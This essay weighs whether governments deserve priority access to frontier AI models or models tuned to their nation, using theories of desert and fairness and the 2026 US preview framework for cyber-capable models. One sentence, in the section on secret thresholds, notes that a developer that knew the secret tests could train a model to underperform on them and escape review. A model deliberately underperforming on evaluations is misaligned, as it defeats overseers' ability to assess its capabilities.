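# Whether governments deserve special access to frontier AI or nationally tuned models

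## Two kinds of claim and the standards for judging them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models decide who may use them, when, and on what terms, within the limits their governments set. States and communities make two demands of these companies. The first is priority access, which means using a model earlier than others, in larger amounts, or on terms that others do not get. The United States government, for example, examines some new models before the public can use them. The second is a nationally tuned model, which is built or adapted to suit the language, law or values of one country or community. Singapore, for example, has spent public money on models for Southeast Asian languages.

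People who argue for special government access or nationally tuned models tend to say that a government or a people deserves them. "Deserves" can mean several different things, and a claim that is strong under one meaning can be hopeless under another. The verdict may also depend on whether one considers the benefit to countries or to individual people, since giving a state a model does not in itself give its residents access.

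### What the claimants ask for

Priority access covers at least four things. One is testing before release, in which a government institute tries to find out what a model can do, for example whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. This needs only a small staff, and the public loses little by waiting. Another is defensive use before release, in which a bank or power company runs the new model over its own software to find and repair flaws before attackers can get the same model. The value lies entirely in the head start, which would disappear if the developer released the model to everyone, including attackers, at the same time.

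Ordinary use is the access the public has, and disputes about it concern prices, usage limits and which countries a company serves. A reserved share of computing capacity is a promise to keep a set number of chips or volume of requests available to one customer. When demand exceeds capacity, a ministry's reserved share reduces what other people can use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) calls a good "positional" if its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others, with votes and legal aid among its examples. A defensive head start is positional in this sense, but a testing slot is hardly positional at all. People left out have a much stronger complaint when the favoured party's gain is their loss, so it matters which of the four things a claimant wants when requesting "access".

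Tuning varies just as much, from changing the training data to fine-tuning an existing model. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. If little of that writing is in a particular language, the model's grammar in that language will usually be clumsier and its information about local courts and schools sparser. Changing the training data alters the model most deeply, but it is also the most expensive option, because the developer has to train a new model or continue training an existing one at length. Fine-tuning costs far less. It trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, including its tone, what it refuses, and its default answers to contested questions. Anyone with the skill and some hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download and run, but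 fine-tuning a closed model requires its developer's help.

Standing instructions are the cheapest way to adapt a model to a country. The operator puts a page of text before every conversation, telling the model, for example, to answer in Welsh or to assume that Brazilian consumer law applies. Instructions don't change the model's parameters, so they cannot supply Welsh that the model never learnt. A request for "a model that reflects our values" might therefore be a request for a page of text or for a training run costing millions, and it would be strange if a company owed the training run as readily as the page of text.

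### Four grounds for a claim

Suppose a minister says that her country deserves early access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides such claims into a deserver, a thing deserved, and a "desert base", the feature of the deserver that makes the thing fitting. A student, for example, deserves a high grade because her work was excellent. Often there is also a distributor, here the teacher. Groups can deserve things too, and so, in ordinary speech, can ancient cities and damaged ecosystems. The idea of a deserving nation is therefore coherent, but its desert base is hard to find.

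Contribution is the most natural basis for a claim to deserve something. A state may have paid for research that a model depends on, or its people may have written the text and recorded the speech that developers used for training. Such a claim rests on what the claimant has already done, so it matters who made the contribution. If millions of individuals wrote the text, many of them dead or living abroad, the credit belongs first to them, and a government that wants to benefit from it has to explain why it is the right body to do so.

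A claim can also rest on need. A hospital system may run on old, insecure software, or the speakers of a small language may have no product that works for them. Philosophers disagree about whether need can be a basis for desert. Some hold that a person must be responsible for whatever makes her deserving, which would rule out most needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters with the case of a child who falls ill through no fault of his own and surely deserves his parents' care. The disagreement matters little here, because a claimant in need can make the same argument without using the word "deserve".

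The third ground is public function. Officials may say that a cyber-defence agency should have a model first because everyone will be safer if it does. That is a good kind of reason for early access, but it doesn't show that the agency deserves it. Punishing an innocent person might also have excellent consequences, as the same entry points out, and nobody thinks he would therefore deserve it. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made the parallel point about university places in an essay for The New York Review of Books. He argued that law schools rightly prefer clever applicants because the community gains from having intelligent lawyers, not to reward the applicants for being clever. An agency that gets a model early is in the same position as the admitted student. If it does the job badly, or another body would do it better, it loses its claim without being denied anything it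 deserved.

The last basis for a claim is membership or status. A state may claim a model because it is an ally or because the developer has its headquarters there, and a people may claim one because it is a people. Some of these claims rest on a rule, such as a treaty, a statute or a contract, and philosophers often call them entitlements to distinguish them from desert. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and kind one. The rich grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Judging an entitlement of this kind requires asking whether the rule is a good one. Other status claims have no rule behind them, so they have to be justified by something about the group itself. A group-based entitlement, in the broad sense that covers both sorts, is a claim that a state or community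 holds as a group, and not only through its individual members.

The word "deserve" often appears in claims that rest on other grounds, probably because it implies merit and the other grounds do not. "We have earned this" sounds better in public than "we need this" or "we are your ally". But few claimants can point to a contribution that sets them apart from other states, and most of the reasons they give concern what they lack, what they would do with the model, or who they are.

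### Standards that count persons

An individual fairness standard judges a distribution by what it gives each person, regardless of the group that person belongs to. The simplest is equal shares, but applying it requires saying what should be shared equally. In later work, Dworkin answered this with an imaginary auction in which shipwrecked people on an island bid for its resources with equal stocks of clamshells. The division is equal once nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. Equal shares in this sense can include different amounts of AI, since a programmer might spend heavily on it and a fisherman nothing without either having grounds for complaint.

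A well-known objection to equal shares is that two people can be made equal by making the better-off one worse off, without helping the other. The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from the unattractiveness of this "levelling down" that people who think they care about equality really care about priority to the worst off, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposes a related rule, the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. Early access for a few could pass that test if it left the patients of the poorest hospitals safer than they would otherwise be.

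Levelling down looks less foolish with positional goods. If some citizens have two votes and others have one, the remedy is to take the second vote away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egalitarianism uses this case against Parfit. The point applies to a commercial head start over rivals, but much less well to a defensive one, because a company that withheld the model from every defender would mainly help attackers, who will soon get something similar.

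Sufficientarians hold that it is especially important to bring people up to a threshold of having enough, and that inequalities above it raise no question of justice. The second claim draws most of the criticism, because it is hard to find a line at which unfairness stops mattering. With AI, a lot depends on where that line falls. Someone with cheap access to a good older model may have enough for any ordinary purpose, in which case she has no complaint about waiting for the new one. A sufficientarian would be more concerned about a person whose language no model handles competently.

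The philosopher and economist John Broome offers a fourth standard, the one most directly connected to the grounds for a claim. By a "claim" he means a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) states his rule that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In one of the paper's examples, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. He promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, though for different amounts, and each man should get back the same fraction of what he is owed, which gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30. In another example, Anna has put one day a week into a joint project worth 20, and Beta has put in three. Each has a claim on that value, but Beta's is three times as strong, so a fair division gives Anna 5 and Beta 15.

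Broome thinks fairness is entirely comparative. Romeo could pay his creditors 5 and 15 and keep the other 20, or pay them nothing, and still treat them just as fairly. Broome does think Romeo ought to pay, but as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, that duty comes from the rest of morality. Wintein and Heilmann think this account of fairness demands too little. They add an absolute requirement to fairness itself, so that Romeo must first satisfy his creditors' claims as far as he can and then, as far as that allows, keep the payments proportional to the claims.

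When a good cannot be split, Broome considers a lottery second best. It gives people with equal claims an equal chance, although only one of them gets the good. Piller adds that people in fierce competition may refuse even a lottery. Piller's example is two rival states that would rather see a prestigious project go to neither than let a fair draw decide between them. Two governments could feel the same way about a frontier model. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on aligning AI systems with human values, applies similar reasoning to the values a model should have. It starts from the fact that people disagree about values and also have claims of different strengths. The speaker concludes that fairness calls for some randomness in the systems' own decisions.

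Two gaps in Broome's rule matter here. First, it doesn't fully explain where claims come from. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude, and otherwise relies on what readers already think. That leaves room for claims based on contribution and need, and perhaps status, but public function fits badly. The reason to give a cyber-defence agency a model first is that the public will be safer, and nobody owes the agency that. Its function is therefore a benefit to weigh against fairness, and may well outweigh it, but it doesn't give the agency a claim. Second, the rule doesn't settle what people have a claim to. Early access for defenders may satisfy a claim to secure hospitals and banks, but it leaves people waiting if their claim is to the model itself.

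None of these standards settles whether fairness applies across borders. Rawls and many of his successors had a single society in mind, and some of them thought that people owe foreigners only humanitarian help, or enough to live on. Global egalitarians answer that the country a person is born in is pure luck and should not determine their prospects. The same dispute applies when a company in one country decides whom to serve in another.

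Whether such principles bind private companies at all is a separate question. Rawls applied his to the "basic structure" of society, its major institutions taken together. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI has become part of this structure where it is used to help decide who gets bail, welfare or credit, and that a purely private goal cannot justify using it in such settings. These examples all involve decisions about people. The argument applies less directly to access to a general-purpose assistant, though it becomes more relevant as more schooling and office work comes to depend on one.

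### Equal respect

A person can have an adequate share, even an equal one, and still have a complaint about how others regard her. The classic discussion is Dworkin's essay on DeFunis, a white applicant whom the University of Washington's law school rejected under a policy that favoured minority candidates. Dworkin distinguishes a right to equal treatment, which is a right to the same share of something as everyone else, as with one vote per citizen, from a right to treatment as an equal. The second is a right to "the same respect and concern as anyone else", and it may call for unequal shares. If a parent has two children, one dying of a disease and the other merely uncomfortable from it, tossing a coin for the last dose of the drug does not show equal concern.

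Dworkin thinks that the second right is the fundamental one and that DeFunis had only that one. The school had to weigh his loss as seriously as anyone's, but it could still turn him down if the community gained more than he lost and no policy without a comparable disadvantage would have achieved roughly the same gain. A school that picked a few middle-class students at random and charged them double to pay for scholarships would fail the last condition, because it could have spread the cost over everyone able to pay. Dworkin also denies that a policy is unjust just because people feel insulted by it. It must have some fault that would exist even if nobody took offence.

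Relational egalitarians locate the wrong in how people relate to one another. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complained that academic writing on equality had come to focus on compensating people for bad luck, a view known as luck egalitarianism. Her *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that an egalitarian theory's principles must express equal respect and concern for all citizens, and that luck egalitarianism fails this test, partly because it offers help out of contemptuous pity for people it marks as inferior. Anderson thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members stand in relations of equality. According to teaching notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), Dworkin's later work holds that a society treats its members as equals only if it devotes equal shares of resources to each life, while Anderson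 holds that it does so if and only if they treat one another as equals.

Other relational egalitarians hold that laws and institutions can express contempt or neglect, and some think this is wrong even when it does no further harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egalitarianism gives the example of care-home staff who talk to an old woman as if she were a toddler. On this view, they wrong her even if she cannot recognise the disrespect and is unaffected by it.

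### The objection in two versions

Premises from Dworkin and Anderson can be used to object that an arrangement treats some people as having lower standing, even if each gets an adequate share. This can be called the equal respect objection, though the name is not established. The nearest labels are the "Disrespect Objection" and the "Argument from Equal Respect" discussed in Cheng (2020), a doctoral thesis, and both are directed at luck egalitarianism.

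One version of the claim is made on behalf of people denied access to a model. Suppose an engineer lives in a country that a company does not serve. She has last year's model, which is good enough for her work, so a sufficientarian would see nothing wrong. She objects that the people who chose which countries to serve gave her interests no weight, or less weight than those of an engineer just across the border. Dworkin's premise supports her if that is true. It does not support her, even if she feels slighted, if the company did weigh her loss and a narrower restriction would not have achieved the same gain in safety. A few weeks' delay for testing is therefore easy to defend, but an open-ended exclusion by nationality needs a much stronger justification. Anderson's premise is harder for the engineer to use because it concerns what citizens of a democratic state owe one another, and she is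 not a fellow citizen of the people who excluded her.

The other version concerns people whom a company does serve, but with a model built around somebody else. For example, a student in Bolivia who writes in Quechua pays the same price as a student in California and gets the same model for the same number of hours, so in Dworkin's terms she has equal treatment. But the model replies in awkward Quechua, and when she asks about a debt to her uncle, its advice is based on a Californian's idea of what relatives owe each other. Her complaint is that the makers treated someone else as the normal user and her as an exception. She might call this "cultural imperialism", which Iris Marion Young, another relational egalitarian, listed among the forms of oppression.

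Her complaint may be weaker than the old woman's, because the care-home staff do something to the old woman, whereas a skew in training data may reflect only which languages people use online. The model can serve Quechua speakers badly without anyone having looked down on them. The complaint gets stronger if the company knows about the gap, could narrow it cheaply, and doesn't bother.

Much also depends on what respect for a person involves. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution?*, a chapter that considers linguistic, ethnic, religious and cultural claimants, examines two accounts. Ian Carter's "opacity respect" means taking people to have the basic capacities of an agent and declining to look any closer. This seems to give the student little, since a model that ignores where she comes from might be fully respectful. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti understands equal respect as an act of recognition,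 which suits the student better. But the act is "individualising", meaning that it is directed at her, and it doesn't obviously require anyone to recognise the Quechua people or the Bolivian state.

A derivative claim is one that a group may make only because meeting it serves the claims of individuals. Suppose a health ministry asks for a model in the national language so that patients can use it. If a foreign product serves those patients equally well, the ministry's claim no longer holds, whereas a non-derivative claim still would.

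Wintein and Heilmann allow a group to hold a claim that none of its members holds alone. When Anna and Beta's project is worth 20, neither can demand the full 20 alone, but together they can, and the trustee dividing the money would wrong the pair by keeping any of it. All of the money still goes to Anna or Beta, however, and they have the claim because of work the two of them did. Their claim therefore only partly resembles a non-derivative claim held by a nation, which would last even if the nation stopped being useful to its people.

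Defenders of non-derivative claims can find more support among relational egalitarians who think a society of equals has value beyond what it does for its members. But something can be valuable without anyone having a right to it. Suppose every Quechua speaker has an excellent model in her own language and is content with it, but the Quechua as a people had no say in how the company made it. A defender of the non-derivative claim has to show that the company still wronged someone, and say whom.

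## The US government's preview of new models and its demand for its own terms

The United States government wants to examine the most capable models before anyone else outside the companies that build them. It argues mainly from public function, the idea that everyone will be safer if certain agencies go first. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own systems. Within two months the government had drawn up a procedure for the next model of that kind.

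### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a way to identify models with dangerous cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for examining them.

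Identification starts with a benchmark, a set of standard tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The benchmarking process is classified. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model passed.

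A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public does. The stated purposes are to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and to promote "secure innovation", a phrase broad enough for almost any technology company to qualify as a partner.

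The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. The order therefore allows the government to have a model for a month and a few chosen companies to have it for several more.

An earlier draft, from May, would have given the government much longer, up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House abruptly postponed a signing planned for late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and the version Trump signed in June was almost the same apart from the shorter period. The cut matters a good deal to developers because, when rivals release new models every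 few months, 90 days is a large part of the time in which a model is worth the most.

Section 3 ends by saying that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. A later clause adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off the partner list cannot use the order to sue. The order doesn't entitle the government to a model either, since it only describes what developers "would be able to" do, and any claim the government has to early access must come from another source.

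The order also offers help to people who will never use a covered model. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. A small hospital might gain more from the fixes than from a model, because it may have no staff who can use the model to search its systems for flaws.

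Some companies had agreed to government testing before the order was issued. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examines models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), bringing the total to five laboratories.

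### The GPT-5.6 preview

The framework faced its first big test before officials had finished designing it. In late June 2026, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

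OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the preview to about 20 partners, whose names it did not publish. It is slightly unclear who chose them. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and passed on the list. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that The Information obtained that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, also reported that the government had approved each partner.

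In a post on X, quoted in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said in its statement that a process like this keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step that should not become the default.

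CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". His comments are some evidence that the review was useful, although he had a clear interest in staying on good terms with the reviewers.

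Whether OpenAI needed permission is disputed. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. That is an accurate description of the order. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had withdrawn them from everyone. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the ban was an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

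The dispute affects what the government has to justify. If OpenAI freely chose to give officials access first, the government didn't need a right to it. If OpenAI agreed because it feared a ban, the government was in effect exercising a power to license models, and would have to defend that power as it would a law. The customers who had to wait are in much the same position either way, since nobody asked for their consent.

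### The framework and the accord since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. The next day officials briefed a few companies on it and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), did not plan to publish it. *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies briefed and adds that the framework excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies that weren't briefed didn't know which models the framework covered or who could become a partner, and it was unclear whether an allied government could become one.

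Trusted partner status had meanwhile become valuable. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the programme and said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A left-right coalition asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that keeping the framework private favours the large companies that have read it. Small developers can hardly prepare for a review whose terms they have never seen, and Semafor reported industry concern that they might stay out of the programme for that reason.

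By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Its public efforts had shifted to a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories promised four layers of checks on their models, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists as internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

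Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December 2026 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. These checks, all of which the companies carry out or pay for themselves, may make models safer, but they don't determine who gets a model first.

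### Testing and defence

Anyone who argues that an agency's public function justifies early access to a model has to show that the agency does something for the public, that it needs the model early to do it, and that the gain is worth what other people lose by waiting. An agency can meet these conditions for one use of a model but not another.

Testing is the easiest use of early access to justify. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the framework but accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, and notes that governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The NSA presumably knows things about foreign hackers that no company knows, so it may spot dangers that a developer's own tests miss. The testing also has to happen before release, because nobody can undo a password theft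 or an attack that has already succeeded. Everyone else has to wait a little longer for the model, but an office worker who got GPT-5.6 on 9 July instead of 26 June lost very little.

The case is weaker if the tests don't reveal much. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that laboratories admit many of their evaluations are imperfect stand-ins for real use, and that results shift with the tools a tester attaches to the model. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced some components of an attack, but not a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below its highest danger level for cyber abilities, while warning that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model. More weeks of testing might settle some of this doubt, but probably not all. De Mooy therefore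 wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

The same reasoning can support more access than the order asks for. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that companies should have to disclose any system at or above the state of the art, whatever its stage of development. If the government wants to learn what the most capable models can do, it makes little sense to start only weeks before release, since a company may already have been using the model internally for months, and a spy could steal it in that time. This is a fair argument for letting the government inspect models earlier, but it doesn't justify letting the government use them.

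CAISI used to share information about models' capabilities with the public. Days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The public still gets some benefit, because developers can fix the problems CAISI finds. But without published assessments, a hospital can't use CAISI's findings to decide whether to rely on a model, and voters can't tell whether the testing is any good.

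There is an equally good reason to use early access for defense. Federal systems hold tax records, medical files and military plans, and a head start in repairing them protects the people in those files. But the same reason applies to power companies and hospitals, and the order allows the government to have access up to 30 days before they do. The head start is a by-product if officials spend that time on testing they had to do anyway, but if they spend it repairing federal networks, the government has to explain why those networks come before the electricity grid.

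One possible answer is that the government's head start helps everyone. Much of the software on federal computers also runs in hospitals and banks, so when an agency finds a flaw and reports it to the manufacturer, the fix reaches people who never had the model. The clearinghouse is supposed to work this way. Early access would then be easy to accept under Rawls's difference principle, because patients at the poorest hospital would be safer than under a simultaneous release.

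That answer depends on the agency reporting what it finds. An intelligence service that discovers a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers, and the NSA does both offensive and defensive work. Semafor's *View*, a column that partly defends the secrecy, suggests that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start, which could help with offense as well as defense. Spying may also protect the public, but a hospital gains nothing directly from a flaw that the NSA keeps to itself, and it remains exposed if someone else finds the flaw. The order leaves limits on "use" to the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell which kind of head start the developers are providing.

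### The government's own use

Most government work with AI is ordinary office work, such as drafting letters, summarising reports and writing software, rather than testing or cyber defence. A better model might be worth buying if it helps a benefits office pay people sooner. But there is little reason for the office to have it two weeks before a charity doing similar work, since neither would lose much by waiting.

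Reserved computing capacity is a harder case because it can leave other people with less. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic planned to extend its Mythos preview to another 70 organisations. The White House opposed the plan, reportedly citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The security concern would have applied however much computing power Anthropic had. In raising the capacity concern, the government was claiming a share of scarce computing power that other organisations wanted to use to repair their own software.

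On public function alone, the government should get priority over the 70 organisations only if its use of Mythos would protect more people, or protect them better, than theirs would have. One agency searching a widely used operating system could do more good than dozens of companies searching their own websites. But giving the government priority in every case would skip that comparison. A more modest precedent is the priority American telephone networks give to certain officials' calls when lines are congested in an emergency, which is easy to defend because it depends on the emergency. Anthropic in any case announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order.

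The government has also asked for special terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of government work. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the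 case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. In a democracy, elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do. A supplier that can refuse certain missions, or change a model while soldiers depend on it, has power over military policy that no voter gave it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that companies routinely limit how customers use their products, and that the people these limits would protect, such as Americans who might come under surveillance, had no part in the negotiations. Any assessment of what the public gains should include their interests.

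Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, it doesn't follow that Anthropic owes it a model without limits. The Pentagon can buy from other developers, and OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems during the dispute. The risk that persuaded the appeals court also applies to any developer that updates its own model and can influence it that way, including one that accepts every military use. The government could answer that a supplier with known objections is more likely to use that power. That is a reason to be careful about depending on Anthropic, but a weaker reason to penalise it for asking for limits.

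### Choosing the other customers

When officials help choose a developer's other customers, they are deciding which private organisations get an advantage over others. This is a different kind of claim from asking for a model to use in their own work.

Public function does support part of this, because the government may have information that the developer lacks. The NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a company on the developer's list, and that giving the company an advanced hacking tool would amount to giving it to the intruders. Officials would then have a good reason to object to that company. They may also know which water companies attackers are probing, which is a reason to suggest adding those companies to the list.

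It's much less clear why officials should approve every customer. OpenAI knows more than the Commerce Department about which of its customers could use GPT-5.6 well, and the government has no secret information to add about most of them. The power to approve customers also lets officials hand out favours. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like that, but little in the public rules would prevent it, since "secure innovation" could cover either party.

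The commercial version is more likely. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems, which helps its depositors without harming anyone else's. If it also uses the model to build better products, it gains at the expense of banks that are still waiting. Only the defensive head start serves the programme's public purpose, but the same access provides both. A rule limiting partners to defensive work during the preview would prevent the commercial use. The framework may contain such a rule, although OpenAI's preview announcement presented GPT-5.6 as a model for coding and biology as well as cybersecurity.

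Another test comes from Broome's idea of fairness, that people should get a good in proportion to the strength of their claims to it. Organisations have the strongest claims to early access if their failure would hurt the most people and they could use the model to prevent it. The order's mention of rural hospitals and community banks fits this test. But the organisations that most need the model are often the least able to use it. The small hospital with the oldest software is also the least able to run a frontier model over it, and a list that favours skilled users will tend to favour large companies. That may still be the best arrangement for the hospital's patients if the skilled users share their repairs. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have, because neither the list of partners nor any account of what they did with the model has been published.

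De Mooy reports that by August roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's arrangements, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose the most, because they have no standing to negotiate.

### Whether a secret threshold can be fair

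Keeping the tests secret has advantages. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. A foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most from them. People accept similar secrecy about how airport staff choose which bags to open, and they can do so without thinking the staff regard them as inferior.

But the government can keep its tests secret and still publish a rule. De Mooy gives the example of export control, where the US government has for decades published how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before a company needs a licence, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. An equivalent rule for AI might name the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It might also set a threshold for training computation. Some American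 proposals have set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a developer can work out before training begins. Computation is a crude measure, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it and later fine-tuning can add abilities with little more. De Mooy would therefore use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

GPT-5.6 illustrates the problem of having no public threshold. OpenAI reported that its model scored 73.5 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 74.2 per cent for the preview version of Mythos, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. An outsider might guess that this near-tie led to the government's request, but a rival whose next model scores 65 per cent has to plan its launch without knowing whether to expect a similar request.

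Dworkin's right to treatment as an equal gives excluded companies a more precise complaint. DeFunis could read the law school's policy and argue that it gave his loss too little weight. A company that the government keeps off the partner list cannot make that argument. Officials may have weighed its interests carefully, but it has no way to find out, and the order gives it no right to ask a court.

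Some remedies don't require full publication. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could read the tests and check that officials apply them evenly. The government could give a developer written reasons with the sensitive parts removed and let it appeal to a different authority, as De Mooy proposes. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law, which RUSI treats as the main contrast with the American order.

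The reasons for secrecy are also weaker for the partners than for the tests. Publishing the partners' names might tell attackers which companies have not yet been able to repair their systems, which may justify withholding the names until the preview ends. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners carries far less risk. If any water company serving more than 100,000 people could apply, publishing that rule would tell an attacker almost nothing about the NSA's benchmark, and it would let water companies know whether to apply.

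## Foreign users and allied governments cut off from US models in 2026

For much of 2026, a Portuguese water company and its government depended on US officials for access to the best American models. The company had nobody in Washington to complain to, while an American water company that officials left off a partner list could at least complain to its member of Congress. Between April and November, the European Union and Britain asked for American models, got some, lost them, and got some back, often without learning why.

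### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists the eleven organisations that headed the project, all of which had their headquarters in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also got to examine Mythos. As of mid-May, no EU government or company appeared to have done so, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

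Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access to the model. OpenAI meanwhile offered Europeans GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for vetted security specialists.

Any account of Anthropic's reasons is partly guesswork. The White House opposed wider distribution of Mythos at the time. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, suggested that Anthropic might also have wanted only the best outside testers, and said that AISI had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If that was the reason, Britain got access first because it was good at testing, and the EU could qualify later by hiring well.

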